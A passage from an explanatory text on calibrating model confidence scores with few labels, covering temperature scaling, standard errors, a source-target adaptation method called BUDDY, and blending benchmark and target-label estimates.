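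A single temperature needs far fewer labels because every answer helps to estimate the same number. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the confidence in answer $i$, and let $p_i$ be the true probability that it is correct. If dividing the log-odds by some temperature $T$ gives the right probabilities, the standard error of the fitted $1/T$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

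The sum includes all the labelled answers, not just those in one bin. Answers with a confidence of exactly 0.5 contribute nothing, because changing the temperature doesn't change their confidence.

Suppose a model uses the confidences 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 equally often, and the correct temperature is 2. The true accuracies are then 60%, 67%, 75% and 81%. With 100 labels, estimating the accuracy at each level separately gives standard errors of 8 to 10 percentage points, while estimating all four from one fitted temperature gives 2 to 5 points. With 16 labels, the standard errors are roughly 19 to 24 points for separate estimates and 6 to 13 points for the fitted temperature. More generally, with $k$ equally filled bins, typical standard errors are about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large for separate estimates as for one fitted temperature, or about three times as large for ten bins.

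The saving depends on the curve having the right shape. If only 27% of answers at confidence 0.5 are correct, as in the earlier label-shift example, no temperature can correct that, however many labels the evaluator has. A fitted temperature also hides differences between question groups with the same confidence. An evaluator needs the larger sample to check whether a single temperature is good enough.

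Whether a few labels help also depends on the size of the original calibration error. Sixteen labels were enough to help in Afrin and Shihab's tests because the judges were so badly calibrated. If a model's confidences are already within five points of the truth, a temperature fitted to 16 answers could easily make them worse.

Experiments with other models suggest that a few dozen labels often achieve much of the possible improvement. Ma and colleagues found substantial improvements with 50 labels, and harder sets needed fewer. If a model is right 94% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers contains about three mistakes, which is little evidence of how confident the model is when wrong. At 35% accuracy, the sample contains more than 30 mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers, but this changes the proportion of right to wrong answers, so the fit would need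 weights to correct for the change.

With only eight labels, the maps that Srey and colleagues tested lowered average ECE on TriviaQA by 12.3 points, compared with 17.5 points with all the available labels, but AUROC fell by 7.4 points. Reporting the sample's accuracy as the confidence in every answer would also lower ECE considerably, so a low ECE from very few labels may mean only that the average confidence is about right.

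### Combining a large source with a small target sample

A team doesn't have to choose between many source labels and a few target labels. *BUDDY* (2026) proposes a method for using both, on the assumption that the two datasets involve the same task and partly overlap. It has three steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of calibrators to the large source dataset.
2. Fit a separate temperature for each question group, to correct errors that differ between groups.
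3. Adapt the result to the target, giving more weight to examples that a classifier finds similar to the target.

The last step minimises a tilted loss. In its usual form, with losses $\ell_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, this is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{t\ell_i}.$$

When $t$ is close to zero, it is nearly the ordinary weighted average. A larger positive $t$ gives the worst-predicted examples more influence, and a negative $t$ gives them less.

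*BUDDY* has finite-sample guarantees on the error of the group temperatures and of the resulting calibration within groups. In tests with few target examples, it consistently improved calibration over the baselines on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It still needs overlap between source and target, and the eight tasks in Afrin and Shihab's experiments had no such overlap, at least as measured by the tasks' vocabulary. A classifier that separates source and target perfectly would give *BUDDY* no useful information about which source examples to emphasise.

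Blending a weighted benchmark estimate with an estimate from target labels can give a smaller error than either alone. Suppose the benchmark estimate of accuracy at confidence 0.8 is typically off by 8 percentage points because users' questions differ from the benchmark's, and the evaluator also has 16 target labels at that confidence, which give an estimate with a standard error of 10 points. If the two errors are independent, the best average gives the target labels a weight of $8^2/(8^2+10^2)=39\%$ and has a typical error of 6.2 points. With 100 target labels, their weight rises to 80% and the typical error falls to 3.6 points, only slightly below the 4 points from the labels alone. With 1,000, the benchmark adds almost nothing at that confidence level. The evaluator usually has to guess the 8-point figure, though, and a guess that is too low gives the benchmark too much weight.
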